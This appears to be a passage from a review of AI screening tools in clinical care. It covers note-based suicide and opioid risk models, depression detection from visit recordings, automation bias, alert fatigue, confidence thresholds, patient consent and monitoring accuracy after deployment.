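Notes seem to add some information about suicide risk. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared notes about 2,842 patients who died by suicide with notes about 14,042 who did not. It matched the two groups on REACH VET score, so that score alone had an AUROC of 0.5 and anything higher had to come from the notes. The best models reached 0.62 for patients at high predicted risk, 0.66 for those at moderate risk and 0.69 for those at low risk.

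The notes added most for the patients REACH VET is least likely to flag. But at the paper's cut-off, the models identified fewer than 3% of the deaths in each risk group, far too few to be usable. For low-risk patients, the informative words included "dementia", "chemotherapy" and "ICU", so the models may partly have detected serious physical illness. The study was retrospective, and no clinician saw the results.

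### A hospital alert based on notes

The closest evaluation of note-based screening in clinical use is for opioid use disorder. The review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* finds stronger evidence for AI screening for opioid use disorder than for alcohol or cannabis use disorder. But most of the 47 studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text* were retrospective.

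Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, introduced a screener at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. Software extracted medical terms from the notes, and a neural network re-estimated the patient's risk whenever someone added a note. If the estimate exceeded 5%, an alert recommended consulting an addiction specialist each time a clinician opened the patient's record. The researchers compared eight months in 2023 with the same months of the two previous years, when doctors consulted the specialists on their own initiative.

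With the screener, 1.51% of hospital stays included a specialist consultation, compared with 1.35% before it. This met the study's aim of showing that the new process was no worse, but the difference could easily be chance. With the screener, 0.71% of patients received medication for opioid use disorder, compared with 0.76% before.

Among patients who saw a specialist, 30-day readmissions fell from 13.7% to 7.9%. Afshar and colleagues estimate that this avoided about 16 readmissions. The alert is unlikely to explain all of them, because only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 came directly through it. At the old rate, about 5 of those 34 patients would have been readmitted, so preventing all 5 readmissions would account for less than a third of the 16. The alert may also have prompted some doctors to order a consultation separately. But the patients who saw a specialist in 2023 may have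 differed from earlier ones, and readmissions among all hospital patients did not change.

UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* makes the result sound stronger than the paper does. It attributes the lower readmission rate to patients identified by AI, whereas the paper compared everyone who saw a specialist in each period. It also reports savings of $108,800, which appears to be the 16 readmissions multiplied by $6,801, the paper's cost of avoiding each one.

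No comparable trial of depression screening from transcripts seems to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the doctor's note. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) analysed 20,302 notes from annual visits in two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes written with an AI scribe contained more psychiatric symptoms than matched notes written without one, but the odds that the doctor made a referral, recorded a new diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant were 17% lower with a scribe.

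*AI hears more but does less in primary care* offers the harmless explanation that the scribes were recording symptoms the doctors had already judged too mild to treat. The study was observational, so doctors who chose to use a scribe may also have differed from those who did not. Still, it gives reason not to assume that doctors will act on symptoms just because software has recorded them.

### When clinicians accept wrong advice

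Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them. In screening, for example, a doctor might make an error of omission by noticing a patient's flat voice but taking the lack of an alert as reassurance. Most experiments test only for errors of commission.

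The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether clinicians and software do better together. The clinicians' average score was almost the same with recommendations (0.356) as without them, while the simulated software would have scored 0.667 alone. So the clinicians followed some of the bad advice and rejected much of the good advice, which shows that a clinician's review does not automatically combine the strengths of both.

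Poor advice may still influence clinicians who notice that it is poor. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated incorrect information from a depression tool less favourably than correct information, but the study did not test their decisions. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful, but still chose worse drugs when they saw those recommendations.

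Studies in other fields have found larger effects. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reliance varies widely, however. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but it contrasts this with a study in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement.

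### When clinicians ignore the alerts

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people stop paying attention because there are too many alerts. At the Wisconsin hospital, the screener produced 4,328 alerts during 157 hospital stays, with a median of 10 per stay. Staff dismissed 3,789 without giving a reason. This does not prove that the alerts were wrong or that nobody read them, since a nurse might reasonably leave the decision to a doctor. But a small survey before the hospital-wide launch had not predicted so many dismissals. All six clinicians who answered it called the alert helpful and said it did not disrupt their work.

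Screening transcripts for depression could be much more disruptive. The Vanderbilt model flagged 8% of visits, whereas the LLM tested on primary care recordings would flag about 42%. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would get about eight alerts, five of them wrong. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found no study that examined the number of alerts or chose a threshold to suit clinicians' workload. It suggests limiting alerts to the few percent of patients at highest risk, which would miss more of the patients whose risk is lower.

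The software could avoid some of the burden without changing the threshold by sending one alert per patient to one named clinician, rather than alerting everyone who opens the record. It could also suppress alerts about patients already in treatment for depression, since the doctor needs those alerts less.

### Showing the passages behind a result

Clinicians might spot errors more easily if they could see the evidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that underlines sentences in a child's records, links them to the DSM criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one paediatric clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

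| | Trainees correct | Fully trained clinicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 13 of 20 | 15 of 22 |
| Tool's suggestion correct | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Tool's suggestion wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

Overall, the participants were less accurate with the tool (57%) than without it (67%), although the difference was not significant. They tended to be more confident with it, and their confidence was about the same whether its suggestion was right or wrong. The zero for trainees is based on only four decisions, and the cases the tool got wrong may have been difficult anyway.

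The researchers meant to remove any statement of the diagnosis from the records, but in one case they accidentally left in a sentence saying that a child called River had autism. The tool wrongly suggested that River did not have autism. Two of the six people who saw this suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who worked without the tool. The underlining may have drawn attention away from the rest of the text, but several people missed the sentence even without the underlining.

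Showing passages is still worth doing because it lets clinicians check them. But visible reasons do not reliably stop people from following bad advice, as the experiments on explanations also found. A better display might also include evidence against the result. For a patient with a high depression score, it could show "I'm enjoying the new job" beside "I can't sleep".

### Recording the clinician's view first

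Another option is to have the clinician make a judgement before seeing the software's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which this helped trainee teachers resist bad recommendations when responding to classroom scenarios. The effect on clinicians could be different, but the same reasoning applies to them, since early advice can influence which facts a person looks for.

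The software could wait until the doctor has answered a question such as "Do you think this patient may be depressed?" and then show its result only if it differs from the doctor's answer. This would reduce alerts and record which cases the doctor had already suspected. If the software flags 100 patients who turn out to have depression, and the doctors had answered "yes" for 90 of them, it has found 10 cases that the doctors had not suspected.

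Doctors would have to answer the question for every patient, including the majority who are well, and might start clicking "no" automatically. The delay also conflicts with alerting doctors early in the visit. A clinic could use the question during a few weeks of testing and then in a random sample of visits.

### Withholding uncertain results

Software can also withhold a result when its confidence is low. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained LLMs on transcripts in which people in South Korea described a happy memory and a painful one. For each person, the model assigns a probability to every PHQ-9 score from 0 to 27. The software adds up the probabilities of scores below the cut-off and of those at or above it, then uses the difference between the two totals as its confidence. If 98% of the probability is on one side and 2% on the other, the confidence is 0.96. This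 measure worked much better than asking the LLM to rate its own confidence.

The AUROC was 0.789 across all 740 people in the test and 0.904 among those whose predictions had a confidence above 0.95. The table describes this selection, using numbers of people calculated from the published percentages.

| Minimum confidence | People given a result | Correct | Wrong | People given no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
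| None | 740 | 539 (73%) | 201 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 401 (80%) | 100 | 239 |
| 0.95 | 85 | 79 (93%) | 6 | 655 |

The score rose because the model no longer classified the 655 hardest cases, not because the model itself improved. These results also use a PHQ-9 cut-off of 5, which includes mild symptoms, rather than the usual 10.

People with borderline symptoms are especially likely to get no result, because the model's confidence is, by design, low when its estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off. People who say little, or who express distress in ways that were rare in the training data, may also be more likely to get no result. A clinic that treated "no result" as negative would stop looking for depression in many of the people whose condition is least obvious. If it instead gave a questionnaire to all 655 people without a result, it would avoid only 85 questionnaires. Withholding fewer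 results is more practical. Medical Economics' *Can AI detect depression based on the way a patient talks* reports on a voice-based tool that classed about 20% of cases as uncertain and recommended a clinician's evaluation for them.

Confident results may also be concentrated among people whose depression is already known. Moon and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.995 on its most confident cases in DAIC-WOZ. The phrases it cited there included "no diagnosis of depression" and "not currently in the therapy", which concern past or current care. If a clinical system is most confident when patients mention a diagnosis or treatment, withholding its less confident results would remove many of the cases where it could detect previously unknown depression.

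A model's high confidence does not guarantee a sound judgement. Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which a version of the model disagreed with the questionnaire despite being highly confident. Both sided with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. The questionnaire may have been wrong in those 12 cases, since some people underreport their symptoms. But the psychiatrists co-wrote the paper and commented on the model's reasoning, so they had apparently seen its answers, and automation bias could have influenced them too. They also had only the transcripts to judge from. In several cases they thought the model's confidence should have been lower, because the person had described a painful past, including in one case the death of a son, but said little about their present mood.

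### Consent when a recording has a second use

A patient who lets an AI scribe record a visit has agreed to help the doctor write a note. Screening the same recording for depression is a different use, and it can produce a result the patient did not ask for, on a subject they may have avoided. That result could stay in their record. Patients who know about the screening might also change what they say. For example, someone who fears losing a job or custody of a child might stop mentioning bad nights.

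The studies above offer limited guidance on how to ask for consent. An ethics board allowed Walsh and colleagues to run the Vanderbilt trial without individual consent. The researchers argued that asking for it could itself prompt a conversation about suicide risk, even when the clinician disagreed with the alert, and so bias the result. That argument is reasonable for a trial that compares alerts, but much weaker for routine screening, whose purpose is to prompt a conversation about mood.

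Asking about screening separately seems fairest, for example, "May we also check the recording for signs of depression? You can say no and still have the scribe." Staff could ask when the patient books, so that nobody has to decide while the doctor waits. The patient should also know who will see a positive result and whether the clinic keeps the score if the doctor disagrees with it. Patients who decline could fill in a PHQ-9 instead. A relative who comes along also needs a say, because the recording will include their voice and perhaps their own troubles.

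Some clinics may prefer to tell patients about the screening and let them opt out, since this would reach more people. An opt-out approach is easier to defend for a low-risk step, such as sending a questionnaire, than for an automatic referral. In either case, patients would not learn from a general consent form mentioning "AI tools" that software is assessing their mental health.

### Checking accuracy after deployment

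A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. If a hospital introduces AI scribes and its notes start to mention more psychiatric symptoms, a model trained on older notes may flag more patients even though the patients are no more ill. New templates, new drugs and a different mix of patients could have similar effects.

One precaution is to run the model silently first. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* describes how the Vanderbilt model calculated scores at routine visits from 2019 without showing them to clinicians. Researchers can then compare the predictions with outcomes that the alerts have not influenced.

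Once the alerts are live, that comparison becomes harder to interpret. If a flag leads to care that prevents a suicide attempt, the flag will look like a false alarm. When depression codes are the standard, the software can instead look more accurate than it is, because a doctor who sees an alert may record depression without a proper assessment. To avoid both problems, a clinic would need independent interviews with a sample of flagged and unflagged patients, or a small random group for whom the software calculates a score but sends no alert. Withholding alerts raises an ethical problem if a score suggests immediate danger.

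Tracking the number of flags is an easy way to spot problems with a model early, but it works only for some designs. Vanderbilt used a fixed threshold of 2%, so a sudden rise in flags would be visible. REACH VET always flags the top 0.1% of patients, so its total would barely change even if the ranking became useless.

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. In the study by Dimambro and colleagues, Black patients made up 5.4% of those who died by suicide but 11.7% of patients with the same REACH VET scores who did not die by suicide. The same score therefore seems to have meant a lower risk for Black patients than for other patients. A clinic that monitored only the overall results would miss this difference.

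Small clinics may be unable to detect a decline by themselves. If the share of correct flags fell from 40% to 30%, a clinic would need to assess about 350 flagged patients before the drop and 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Clinics that use the same software could pool their results if they also check each site separately for local problems, such as a new template.
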